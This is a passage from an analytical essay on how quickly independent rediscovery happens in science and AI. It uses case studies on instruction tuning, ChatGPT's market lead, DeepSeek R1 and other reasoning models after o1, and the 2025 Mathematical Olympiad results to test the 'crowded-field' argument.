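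The crowded-field argument requires rediscovery to happen quickly, not just eventually. If a discovery has a 10% chance of being made again each year, there is an even chance that the second discoverer will take more than six and a half years. For half of all leads to end within six months without any copying, the yearly chance would have to be 75%. Science as a whole is far below this rate, and only the most intense races, such as the one for a Covid-19 vaccine, plausibly reach it.

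### Science divided by war and politics

Historical events have sometimes separated groups of scientists who started with much the same knowledge. If discoveries were nearly inevitable, the groups should have kept making the same discoveries.

The First World War delayed scientific journals from enemy countries by more than a year and largely ended conferences with speakers from both sides. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger found that the share of citations going to papers from the other side fell by 85%. They also compared paper titles. According to Clancy, a typical American paper before the war was about as similar to the closest papers from Germany and its allies as to the closest other American ones. During the war, the two sides' titles became less alike every year. The gap stopped growing when the war ended but didn't fully close.

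This evidence against inevitable discovery is not very strong. Titles show what scientists were working on, but two papers on different subjects may contain the same useful idea. The war may also have changed what governments wanted from their scientists.

Soviet and American mathematicians were partly isolated from each other for much longer. Borjas and Doran describe how Andrei Kolmogorov built a school of mathematicians in Moscow whose members studied subjects that received much less attention in the United States. When the isolation ended, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem he had been unable to solve for 20 years. He had already asked everyone in America who might have known how to solve it. Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. American mathematicians also began citing Soviet papers much more often.

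If the chance of rediscovery were only 2 or 3% a year and the separation had been complete, most Soviet discoveries would have been new to Americans, but Clancy isn't sure they were. The end of the isolation greatly affected mathematicians' jobs, but the total number of papers and the citations to them changed little. Perhaps Americans had already learned of the most important results or found them independently. He suggests taking the 100 most cited Soviet papers that hadn't reached the West and checking how many had an American equivalent. This would be a much better guide to how often important discoveries are repeated than an average over all papers.

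Secret research sometimes provides a cleaner test of whether someone else would make the same discovery. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a way for people to exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented essentially the same method at MIT in 1977, and GCHQ didn't reveal its work until 1997. Merton would have expected the second discovery, but GCHQ still kept its lead for about four years. Neither this one well-known case nor the 1922 list can establish how often discoveries are duplicated.

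### Ideas that look important only afterwards

Clancy thinks the discoveries we could most easily have missed are those that seem unimportant beforehand but turn out to be important. As in the search model, few people look for them, so they can remain unfound for a very long time.

The Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna Covid-19 vaccines depended on a discovery like this. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that chemically altering messenger RNA stops it from provoking a strong immune reaction. Few people paid attention at the time, and Karikó's university had already demoted her for failing to win grants. Both vaccines used altered RNA. CureVac used unaltered RNA, and its vaccine was only about 48% effective in its main trial, although a lower dose and new variants may also have contributed. Somebody else might have made the same discovery, but there was no crowd of teams looking for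 it, as there was for the vaccine.

The record therefore supports the crowded-field argument best for advances whose value the labs can already see. More money should attract more researchers to those advances, but it may attract hardly anyone to an idea like Karikó and Weissman's until somebody has shown what it can do.

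## Instruction tuning and other methods published by several groups at once

Between April 2021 and March 2022, four research groups published ways of training a language model to follow written instructions. Three of them used nearly the same method, instruction tuning, and the fourth combined it with human ratings. The method was new in 2021, and the papers are a good record of who did what and when. As of 2026, instruction tuning is a routine stage in building almost any chatbot, and no lab gains a lead by having it.

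### Teaching a model to follow instructions

A language model learns by predicting the next word of existing text, so it tends to continue a request instead of carrying it out. When OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments. Users could get better results by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, but this took effort and the results depended on the wording.

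Instruction tuning trains the model further on many tasks phrased as instructions. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, did this in four steps:

1. They took 62 public datasets that already paired inputs with correct outputs, such as film reviews with a label of positive or negative, and sorted them into 12 types of task.
2. For each dataset they wrote ten templates that put the task in ordinary language. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for example by asking for a film review instead of a verdict on one.
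3. They put each example into a randomly chosen template, mixed all the datasets together and trained an existing language model on the result.
4. They tested the model on a type of task that they had left out. To test translation, for instance, they used a version that had trained on other types of task but never on translation.

A translation dataset holds pairs of sentences, such as "The dog runs" and "Le chien court". A template turns the first into the prompt "Please translate this sentence to French: 'The dog runs.'", and the second becomes the answer the model should give. Wei and colleagues also trained one model on the bare pairs and another on pairs with just the name of the task and dataset. Both did substantially worse on unseen tasks, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the gain.

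### Four papers in a year

The earliest of the four was *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021). It came mainly from the Allen Institute for AI, in April, and introduced a collection of tasks called Natural Instructions. Wei and colleagues at Google followed in September with a model called FLAN. Six weeks later, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) presented T0, a model from an open collaboration called BigScience. OpenAI published last, in March 2022, with *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which described InstructGPT.

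All four groups compared their models with GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters:

| Published | Model | Parameters | Data | Result against GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | BART, trained on Natural Instructions | 140 million | 61 tasks from 9 datasets | Scored 32 against 24 on unseen tasks |
| September 2021 | FLAN | 137 billion | 62 datasets | Better on 20 of 25 datasets |
| October 2021 | T0 | 11 billion | 62 datasets | As good or better on 9 of 11 datasets |
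| March 2022 | InstructGPT | 1.3 to 175 billion | Prompts from customers and contractors | Largest version preferred 85% of the time |

The April result is the least reliable. The scores measure how much a model's answer overlaps with a reference answer, and the instructions included examples of wrong answers, which GPT-3 handled badly. Without those examples, GPT-3 scored 44 and the small model 35. When Mishra and colleagues removed the instructions entirely, the small model scored 13, which is better evidence that the method worked.

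FLAN's lead over GPT-3 also depends on how GPT-3 is prompted. FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 datasets when GPT-3's prompt contained no worked examples, but on only 10 when it did. Instruction tuning did little for tasks that already consist of finishing a sentence, because an instruction adds nothing to them. FLAN beat the untuned model on only three of seven such tasks. T0 did well for a model with about a sixteenth of GPT-3's parameters, and its researchers reported the median score over many wordings of each task.

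The groups agree that their work overlaps. Sanh and colleagues write that FLAN "shares largely the same method" as T0. In a later revision of their paper, Wei and colleagues say the same of T0's setup and describe InstructGPT as a model of similar size that also learns from human ratings. Mishra and colleagues call FLAN and T0 concurrent work with a similar goal. They think their own instructions are more complete, because researchers wrote them for the human workers who produced the datasets, whereas the other two groups wrote theirs afterwards. Ouyang and colleagues place all three in a line of research going back to 2019, which has consistently found that training models on many tasks with instructions helps them with new ones.

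### What OpenAI added

InstructGPT was trained on human feedback as well as instructions. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, many of them from OpenAI's customers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. Contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each prompt, and a second model learned to predict their rankings by giving each answer a score. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). An answer that scores one point higher than another therefore has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to adjust the first model so that the second gave its answers high scores. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

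Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 datasets, using about a million examples from each. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the FLAN version 78% of the time and to those of the T0 version 79% of the time. Academic datasets favour tasks that are easy to mark, such as classifying text or answering questions, but these made up only about 18% of what customers wanted. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The test prompts came from customers whose prompts weren't in the training data. The comparison still favours InstructGPT because these customers used the same OpenAI service, but they were using it for real tasks. All four groups had the general idea, but OpenAI had the most useful data because it already had customers.

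Contractors preferred the answers of even the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. This fits poorly with the prediction of small steps, because Christiano had told Cotra that a gain equivalent to a tenfold increase in size would be evidence for Yudkowsky's side, and this gain was well above that. Christiano co-wrote the InstructGPT paper and had helped develop learning from human feedback years earlier.

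He could reply that the contractors judged how well a model did what the user wanted, which is what the training aimed at. On several academic tests, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 until the researchers changed the training to limit the damage. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given worked examples. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI says the training "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had. So the model became much more useful while its underlying ability changed little, which fits Yudkowsky's claim that a small technical step can cause a jump in usefulness.

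### How independent the four groups were

Although OpenAI published last, it had the method first. In January 2021, three months before the earliest of the four papers, it began selling developers access to an early version of InstructGPT trained only on the contractors' written answers. The model that Mishra and colleagues tested as "GPT-3" was davinci-instruct, one of these early InstructGPT models. Outsiders could therefore see that a model could be trained to follow instructions before anyone had published a method for doing so.

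Wei and colleagues cite the April paper, as do Sanh and colleagues, so either group may have taken something from it. Wei and colleagues credit Maarten Bosma with the original idea for FLAN but don't say when he had it.

FLAN and T0 are the best candidates for a true multiple. The T0 team had almost certainly begun before FLAN appeared, because the six weeks between them is very little time to collect prompts from 36 people at 24 institutions, train a model and write up the results. The two groups also reached different conclusions about small models. Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unseen tasks, while Sanh and colleagues found that it helped a model with 3 billion. Sanh and colleagues suggest that their use of another kind of network and more varied prompts might explain the difference.

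This disagreement matters for the search model described earlier, in which labs may drop an idea because it looks bad in a small test. A group that copied Google's design at small scale would have dropped instruction tuning, while a group with another design saw the method's value on a model that anyone could download.

The two teams were connected, though. T0 is a version of T5, a 2019 Google model that treats every language task as turning input text into output text. T5's lead author, Colin Raffel, was one of T0's main authors. T0 used a variant of T5 that Brian Lester and others had adapted at Google, and Lester is also an author of FLAN. Wei and colleagues borrowed T5's way of mixing datasets and thanked two other T5 authors for help. Khashabi, who worked on the April paper, had already put 20 question-answering datasets into one format in 2020. Everybody had also read the GPT-3 paper,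 which made prompts a popular way to get a model to do any language task.

The step also took little computing power for anyone who already had a large model. Tuning FLAN took about 60 hours on 128 processor cores and used roughly 250 million tokens of text, about a ten-thousandth of the amount in the original model's training collection. InstructGPT's training took less than 2% of the computing power that had gone into GPT-3. Training the large model itself took far more, and OpenAI had been well ahead in that with GPT-3.

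Instruction tuning resembles Ogburn and Thomas's example of the steamboat, which combined two existing inventions, the boat and the steam engine. Once T5 and GPT-3 existed, somebody was very likely to combine training on many tasks with prompts in ordinary language. The simultaneous publication therefore supports the view that no single group was essential. It is weaker evidence that many rivals were each searching from scratch, because a few shared papers had led them all to the same idea.

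### ChatGPT's lead

By early 2022 the method was public. BigScience had released T0 and its prompts for download, and Google had published the code for FLAN's data. Fortune (2022) reported in January that OpenAI was making InstructGPT the default for all its customers. By April researchers could treat instruction following as established. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), for example, cites FLAN, T0 and InstructGPT together as evidence that language models can follow instructions. Anthropic also described an assistant trained with human feedback in April, and DeepMind described another in September.

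OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview to get feedback from users, and called it a sibling of InstructGPT (OpenAI, 2022). It was trained with the same methods as InstructGPT but slightly different data, including conversations in which trainers wrote both sides. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) cites estimates that ChatGPT had 100 million users by January, which would make it the fastest-growing internet service ever.

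OpenAI's rivals weren't far behind technically when it released ChatGPT. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023) that the underlying technology wasn't necessarily better than Google's or Meta's. Meta had released a chatbot called BlenderBot three months before ChatGPT. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said people found BlenderBot boring because Meta had made it so safe. For instance, it changed the subject if a user asked about religion.

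By late 2021, Google had separately tuned the same pretrained model to follow instructions, producing FLAN, and to hold a conversation, producing the chatbot LaMDA. It let the public try LaMDA only in a limited form. Mustafa Suleyman, who worked at Google then and later ran Microsoft's AI business, claims in ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’* that he and others were desperate to release it. He says about half the people at Google thought it would never be safe or would undermine the search business. He lost that argument and then went to a competitor, so his account isn't neutral, but The Philadelphia Inquirer heard similar things from employees, who had sent memos for years about adding chat to search. They also understood why Google hesitated, since a single answer leaves less room for advertisements and makes Google more responsible for mistakes.

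ChatGPT changed that quickly. Fortune (2023) reports that the launch set off a "code red" at Google, which announced a test of its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February. McKinsey's *Timeline of some of the major large language model (LLM) developments* dates Anthropic's Claude to 14 March and Bard's release to 21 March. OpenAI's lead in popular general chatbots therefore lasted about three and a half months. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, later said in City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* that he was excited by ChatGPT because he "knew the window had shifted". This is again the effect of a demonstration, since Google already knew how to build a chatbot but learned from ChatGPT how much people wanted one.

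OpenAI's short head start still led to a large lead in users. In October 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT, while Google reported 650 million monthly users for Gemini, Bard's successor. Monthly figures include people who use a product less than once a week, so comparing both products over the same period would show a wider gap.

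The crowded-field argument is about capability, and ChatGPT was hardly an advance in capability that OpenAI alone had made. But people who find the argument reassuring often want to know whether one company will end up with most of the power or money, and a company can gain a lot of both by being the first to release what several others have already built. Customer feedback can also turn a product lead into a technical one. Riedl thought OpenAI's real advantage was two years of feedback from its models' users. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer who had left Google to found Character.AI, said that engagement rose by more than 30% the first time his company applied users' feedback.

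The episode also counts against a simple reading of Christiano's second premise. A chatbot was worth a great deal of money, yet the company perhaps best placed to build one held it back, partly to protect its existing revenue. Competition corrected the mistake within months, but only after OpenAI had tried the product in public. Developers could also have tried releasing a chatbot. VentureBeat (2022) reports that OpenAI released text-davinci-003, a new model built on InstructGPT, in the same week as ChatGPT, and earlier instruction-following models had been on sale for almost two years.

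### Other methods that appeared together

Instruction tuning isn't the only method in machine learning that several groups published at about the same time:

- Variational autoencoders are networks that learn to compress data and to generate new examples of it. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling in Amsterdam posted the method on 20 December 2013. Danilo Rezende and colleagues at DeepMind posted essentially the same training technique on 16 January 2014.
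- Flow matching trains a network to turn random noise into an image, or other data, by moving it along a smooth path. Xingchao Liu and colleagues posted a version called rectified flow on 7 September 2022. Michael Albergo and Eric Vanden-Eijnden posted theirs, stochastic interpolants, on 30 September, and Yaron Lipman and colleagues posted flow matching on 6 October.
- Speculative decoding speeds up a large language model by having a small one draft several words ahead, which the large one then checks all at once. Researchers at Google posted it on 30 November 2022, and researchers at DeepMind posted nearly the same method on 2 February 2023.

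The last pair is weak evidence about rivals, because Google and DeepMind belong to the same parent company. Variational autoencoders were developed when few people worked on such models and little money was involved, so a field doesn't have to be crowded in Christiano's sense for two groups to develop the same method at about the same time. It may be enough that both have read the same papers and run into the same obstacle.

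Conference deadlines also bunch papers together. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) accepted FLAN and T0 for its 2022 meeting, which had an early October deadline, and all three flow papers for its 2023 meeting, which had a late September deadline. Groups that started months apart would have had a reason to finish in the same few weeks.

These examples are well known because they coincide, so, like the old lists of multiples, they can't be used to estimate how common duplication is. ICLR received nearly 5,000 papers for its 2023 meeting. If just under 5% of them were in a race, the share Hill and Stein found for protein structures, that would be almost 250 papers from one conference. We could see a handful of famous coincidences over ten years even if the rate were far lower.

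Nobody seems to have made a systematic count for machine learning like Hill and Stein's for proteins. Hill and Stein could rely on their archive's secrecy, but machine-learning researchers usually post a paper as soon as it is ready, and anyone working on the same idea can then change course, hurry or give up. A count should still be possible, because ICLR makes most rejected submissions public as well as accepted ones. Researchers could take a random sample and look for matching papers submitted for the same deadline, excluding any that were already online.

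Conference organisers evidently expect some duplication, since they have rules for it. NeurIPS, another large conference, has generally treated papers that appeared less than two months before its deadline as concurrent, so authors needn't compare their work with them. ICLR's guide for its 2023 reviewers allowed four months and counted from peer-reviewed publication, not from online posting. By that standard, even the Natural Instructions paper would be concurrent with T0. It had been online for six months when T0 appeared, but no conference published it until May 2022.

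The rules are meant to treat authors fairly, and they don't establish whether teams knew of each other's work. A team can read a rival's paper online, finish its own within the permitted period and honestly call the two concurrent. Authors also have a reason to call a rival method concurrent, because reviewers then can't mark them down for failing to beat it.

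## Reasoning models after September 2024

Instruction tuning made models far more useful, but it did little for problems that take many steps. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which works through many intermediate steps before it answers. Reasoning models are a harder test of the crowded-field argument than instruction tuning, because one lab was clearly first and the gain was large. By the end of February 2025, five other companies had released reasoning models.

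### How a reasoning model learns

Labs train reasoning models mostly by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, so nobody has to write out worked solutions. The model attempts each problem several times, a program grades each attempt, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely.

DeepSeek's researchers describe their version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). They used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which a correct answer to a mathematics problem gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0. (Answers in the required layout earn a second reward of equal weight, which the example below leaves out.) The algorithm then works out an advantage for each answer, which measures how much better it did than the others in its group:

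A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Suppose the correct answer is 12, and four attempts end in 12, 10, 14 and 144. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. The correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73, and the other three get about −0.58 each. If three attempts had been correct, each of them would have got only about 0.58, so a correct attempt changes the model more when few of the others are correct.

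Let ρ_i be the probability of answer i under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that produced it. Training increases the average of ρ_i × A_i, which makes answers with positive advantages more probable and the rest less probable. To keep each update small, the method limits how much ρ_i can count and penalizes the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself. Every step in a correct answer gets the same credit, even if it was useless, but over many attempts the useful steps appear in correct answers more often.

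PPO, the older algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, needs a second network, about as large as the model being trained, to predict how well an answer will score. GRPO instead uses the average score of a group of answers to the same question, which saves a lot of computing power. For reasoning problems, DeepSeek also avoided using a trained model to score answers, because training tends to push a model toward answers that the scoring model wrongly rates highly.

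If a model's attempts at a problem are all right or all wrong, it learns nothing from that group of attempts. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant of GRPO that discards such groups. The model must therefore solve a problem occasionally before it can learn to solve it reliably. DeepSeek used 16 attempts per problem. With groups of that size, if the model solves a problem 15% of the time, 93% of its groups will contain both right and wrong answers. At 1%, only 15% of groups will, and at 0.1%, fewer than 2% will. So the method couldn't do much for hard mathematics until ordinary language models were fairly good at it, and several labs' models reached that level at around the same time.

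DeepSeek first applied the method to its general model V3 without showing it any worked solutions. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved its score from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Its answers grew longer during training, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. The answers were also hard to read and mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek added example solutions and more rounds of training to make R1.

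### Six companies in five and a half months

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives scores for o1-preview and for the full o1, which the company wasn't yet ready to release. On AIME 2024, its earlier model GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems on a single attempt, o1-preview solved 44.6% and o1 solved 74.4%. The releases that followed, with single-attempt scores on the same exam, were:

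| Date | Model | Company | AIME 2024 | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | OpenAI | 44.6% | 0 |
| 20 November 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 52.5% | 69 |
| 28 November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 50.0% | 77 |
| 19 December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 73.3% (version of 21 January) | 98 |
| 20 January 2025 | R1 | DeepSeek | 79.8% | 130 |
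| 20 January 2025 | Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | 77.5% | 130 |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 61.3% | 165 |

When DeepSeek (2024) announced R1-Lite-Preview, it claimed that the model matched o1-preview on mathematics. *Reasoning Revealed* reports that the model beat o1-preview on two mathematics tests but did worse on graduate-level science, practical coding and logic puzzles. The announcement surprised people who followed the field. One person wrote in a forum post that day, *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, that they had thought Chinese companies were at least a year behind.

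The length of OpenAI's lead depends on what counts as having the capability. DeepSeek took 69 days to beat the AIME score of o1-preview, the model OpenAI had released. It took 130 days to beat the 74.4% that OpenAI reported for the full o1 on the day it released o1-preview. But customers couldn't use the full o1 until 5 December, 46 days before DeepSeek released R1.

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each is worth more than three percentage points, and R1's 79.8% isn't meaningfully better than the 79.2% scored by a later version of o1. Companies also don't all test the same way. Because the exam took place in early 2024, its problems could have been included in the training data of later models. DeepSeek removed matching passages but acknowledged that it couldn't catch paraphrases.

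The 2025 exam is a useful check because students sat it after R1's release. R1 averaged 11.3 out of 15, o1 12.0 and GPT-4o 2.0, so R1 had nearly caught up with o1 in mathematics. It was further behind in factual knowledge, scoring 30.1% against o1's 47.0% on a test of short questions.

The dates also fit poorly with the earlier race model, in which each rival is equally likely to succeed on any day. The five rivals took 108 days on average to release their first reasoning model in the table. If they had been working independently at that steady rate, the first should have succeeded after about 22 days, and there was only about a 4% chance that none would succeed in the first 69 days. Instead, there were no releases for two months and then several close together. Moonshot had also announced a mathematics model, k0-math, in mid-November, which makes the cluster slightly tighter. One would expect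 this pattern if the labs all reacted to o1 and needed a couple of months to build something. The calculation is rough because it leaves out any lab that tried and failed.

### What labs were doing before o1

If DeepSeek and the others would have built reasoning models at about the same time without o1, that would strongly support the crowded-field argument. They did have some of what they needed. *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, and cited work from 2023 that had already used reinforcement learning to improve mathematical reasoning. But the gains from reinforcement learning were modest. It raised the score of DeepSeek's small model from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a collection of competition problems, whereas o1-preview later scored 85.5%.

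Another early example is *Tulu 3* (2024), in which researchers led by the Allen Institute for AI coined the phrase "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". They replaced the learned judge with a program that checks the answer, and got better results on school mathematics without losing performance elsewhere. They published in November, ten weeks after o1-preview, so this isn't clear evidence of independent discovery. However, they credited earlier work by Amirhossein Kazemnejad and colleagues, who posted a paper on mathematics in early October, three weeks after o1-preview. That is very little time for such a project, so the group had almost certainly begun before o1-preview came out.

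Other researchers were therefore working in the right area. But they hadn't published the most important discovery, which was that a strong model given enough of this training will produce very long chains of reasoning and solve many more problems. DeepSeek credits Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo with demonstrating this at the company, but *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't give the date. If they did it before 12 September 2024, they made the discovery independently.

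DeepSeek's early failures may explain why more groups hadn't found the method. Its researchers first tried it on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME. The answers got longer but became repetitive. The method began to work well on models with 32 billion parameters or more. Gundlach and colleagues worried about ideas like this, which look poor in small tests.

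Not every attempt failed. DeepSeek also trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a small Alibaba mathematics model, and it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version Alibaba had tuned in the ordinary way. Alibaba released the base model in August 2024, before o1-preview, so the base model couldn't have learned from o1's answers. This is good evidence that the method works without copying o1. It doesn't show whether DeepSeek had the idea before o1, because the description doesn't make clear whether the experiment also predates o1-preview.

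### What OpenAI gave away

A lab that already had GRPO and a strong model could have learned a lot from OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's chain of thought (its written intermediate steps). It also published charts showing that accuracy kept rising with more training and with more time spent on each answer. Rivals could therefore see that it was worth spending much more money on a method many of them had tried on a small scale.

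OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought from users, who saw only a summary. It gave several reasons, including user experience, monitoring the unaltered reasoning for signs of manipulation, and "competitive advantage". But the announcement included full examples from o1-preview on several difficult problems, which showed how the model broke a problem into parts, identified its mistakes and started again. The examples were far too little text to train a model on, but enough to show researchers what successful reasoning looked like.

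The work that followed o1-preview over the next two months looks like a response to it. DeepSeek compared R1-Lite-Preview with o1-preview and published its own chart of accuracy against thinking time. According to *Reasoning Revealed*, R1-Lite-Preview's AIME score rose from 21% with fewer than 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 66.7% with more than 100,000.

DeepSeek could also have done the work in the two months between o1-preview and R1-Lite-Preview, so the short gap doesn't prove that it had started earlier. It trained R1-Zero on 512 chips in about 198 hours, and the extra training for R1 took another 80 hours, for a total of less than 12 days. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, DeepSeek puts the cost at $294,000, including some data preparation. That figure excludes the failed experiments and the far more expensive training of V3, but trying the method was cheap for a lab that already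 had a strong general model.

Most plausibly, several labs already had most of the pieces, and seeing o1 led them to combine these and spend much more on the result. This is another example of the "four minute mile" effect, which shortens leads. It isn't quite what the crowded-field argument predicts, though, because the rivals may have needed another lab to go first.

### The dispute over OpenAI's outputs

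Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* cites media reports from January 2025 that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. OpenAI didn't publish evidence that would let outsiders check this.

Before *Nature* published the R1 paper on 17 September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 hadn't learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged in the paper that some web pages in V3's training data contained "a significant number" of answers generated by OpenAI models, so V3 may have picked up some ability from them indirectly. They said this text came from ordinary web pages and that they hadn't deliberately added any OpenAI outputs in the final phase of V3's initial training.

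DeepSeek also gives July 2024 as the cutoff for that web data. If this is right, V3's base model can't have learned from o1, because o1's outputs weren't public until September. It could have learned from GPT-4 and similar models, but those scored badly on AIME, so copying them wouldn't have been enough to produce R1-Zero's 77.9%.

OpenAI's decision to hide o1's reasoning also counts against the copying explanation. DeepSeek's experiments show that chains of reasoning are very valuable to a copier. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 47.0% on AIME when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning alone, while a model of the same size trained on R1's written reasoning scored 72.6%. Companies that used o1 through the normal service got its answers and a summary of its reasoning, but not the full reasoning that makes this kind of copying effective.

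DeepSeek had more opportunity to copy OpenAI outputs in the later stages of R1's training, which included about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other general tasks, partly reused from V3. DeepSeek hasn't released these examples, and OpenAI outputs would have been useful among them. Copying could have made R1 a better chatbot, but it wouldn't explain R1's mathematical ability.

The peer reviewers could judge the method better than the data. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the paper, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", which lets others verify and improve its algorithms. But the company didn't publish its training data, according to Scientific American. A researcher in AI governance called for mandatory documentation of data and independent audits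 in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover*. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, another reviewer, couldn't rule out that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's outputs, but thought, based on other labs' replications, that it probably hadn't needed them.

OpenAI renewed the accusation in February 2026. According to the Taipei Times (2026), it told a US House committee in a memo that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs, using new methods to avoid detection. The memo concerned training for the next generation of R1. Just Security also reports OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and concludes from this and a similar complaint by Anthropic that engineering alone doesn't explain China's efficiency gains. That may be true of later models, but copying in 2026 can't explain a model from January 2025.

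In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also accused foreign actors, China in particular, of distillation campaigns. He warned that the resulting products may look as good as American ones on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International. No new public evidence about how DeepSeek trained R1 has emerged from these accusations or from the larger ones later in 2026.

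### How to find out

Dated internal records would be the best evidence of whether other labs made the discovery independently or were reacting to o1. If DeepSeek, Google or Moonshot has logs from before o1's announcement on 12 September 2024 in which a model's accuracy rises as its chains of reasoning get longer, that lab had already made the discovery. A plan or a small GRPO experiment wouldn't be enough, since DeepSeek had published those in February. Records of how much computing power each lab assigned to this work in the weeks before and after the announcement would also help. A sudden tenfold increase on 13 September would be hard to explain except as a reaction to o1.

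To test for copying, an auditor would need DeepSeek's training data and OpenAI's account records. OpenAI could show when accounts linked to DeepSeek requested large numbers of answers, and the auditor could look for those answers in the data. Even if the auditor found a match, it would not show how much the answers helped. To measure that, someone would have to repeat the training from a base model trained without AI-generated text and see how much worse the result was. It would be cheaper to start from a model that a lab finished before ChatGPT came out, but such models may be too weak at mathematics for the method to work.

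Without evidence of when a rival lab began its work, its model's release date can't show whether the lab found the advance independently. A lab that began before o1 was released and one that began the next day could both have released a model in November 2024.

### The Olympiad of July 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad was a harder test, because contestants have to write full proofs. DeepSeek had left proofs out of R1's training because a program can't easily check them. In July 2025 both OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported that an experimental reasoning model had solved five of the six problems within the students' time limit of two 4.5-hour sessions. Each model scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal.

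OpenAI announced its result on 19 July, after three former Olympiad medallists it had asked to grade each proof separately agreed on the scores. Google DeepMind announced its result on 21 July, after the Olympiad's coordinators had graded its proofs by the standards they used for students. Google's grading was therefore more independent of the company, though OpenAI published its proofs so that others could examine them.

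These results are better evidence of parallel discovery than the first reasoning models are. Neither company had released its model or published its method for training the model to write proofs, so neither could have copied the other's outputs or followed its paper. Ideas could still have spread through staff moves or gossip. Both companies had also been working towards the Olympiad for some time. DeepMind had reached silver-medal standard the year before with 28 points, using systems that needed people to translate the problems into a formal language and took up to three days on some of them.

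The two-day gap between the announcements is almost no evidence of how far ahead either lab was. The Olympiad takes place once a year, and both labs tested their models on it as soon as they could. If one had reached gold standard in September 2024 and the other in June 2025, they would still have announced in the same week. The equal scores are also weaker evidence of equal ability than they seem, because both models solved the five easier problems and failed the sixth, which nearly all the students also failed. One model could have been considerably better than the other and still scored the same 35 points.

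The start-up Harmonic reported the same score a week later, with proofs that a computer could check. In November 2025 DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, an open-weight model that it said also solved five of the six problems. The problems and solutions had been public for four months by then, so this result is less reliable.

### How big a jump, and for how long

The first reasoning models brought a very large gain in mathematics. OpenAI described o1-preview and o1 in a single announcement, with AIME scores of 44.6% and 74.4%, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. Independent testing also found a large gain. On a similar mock exam, o1-preview scored 31% (Epoch AI, *o1-preview*), while leading models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had released between May and July scored 6 to 10%.

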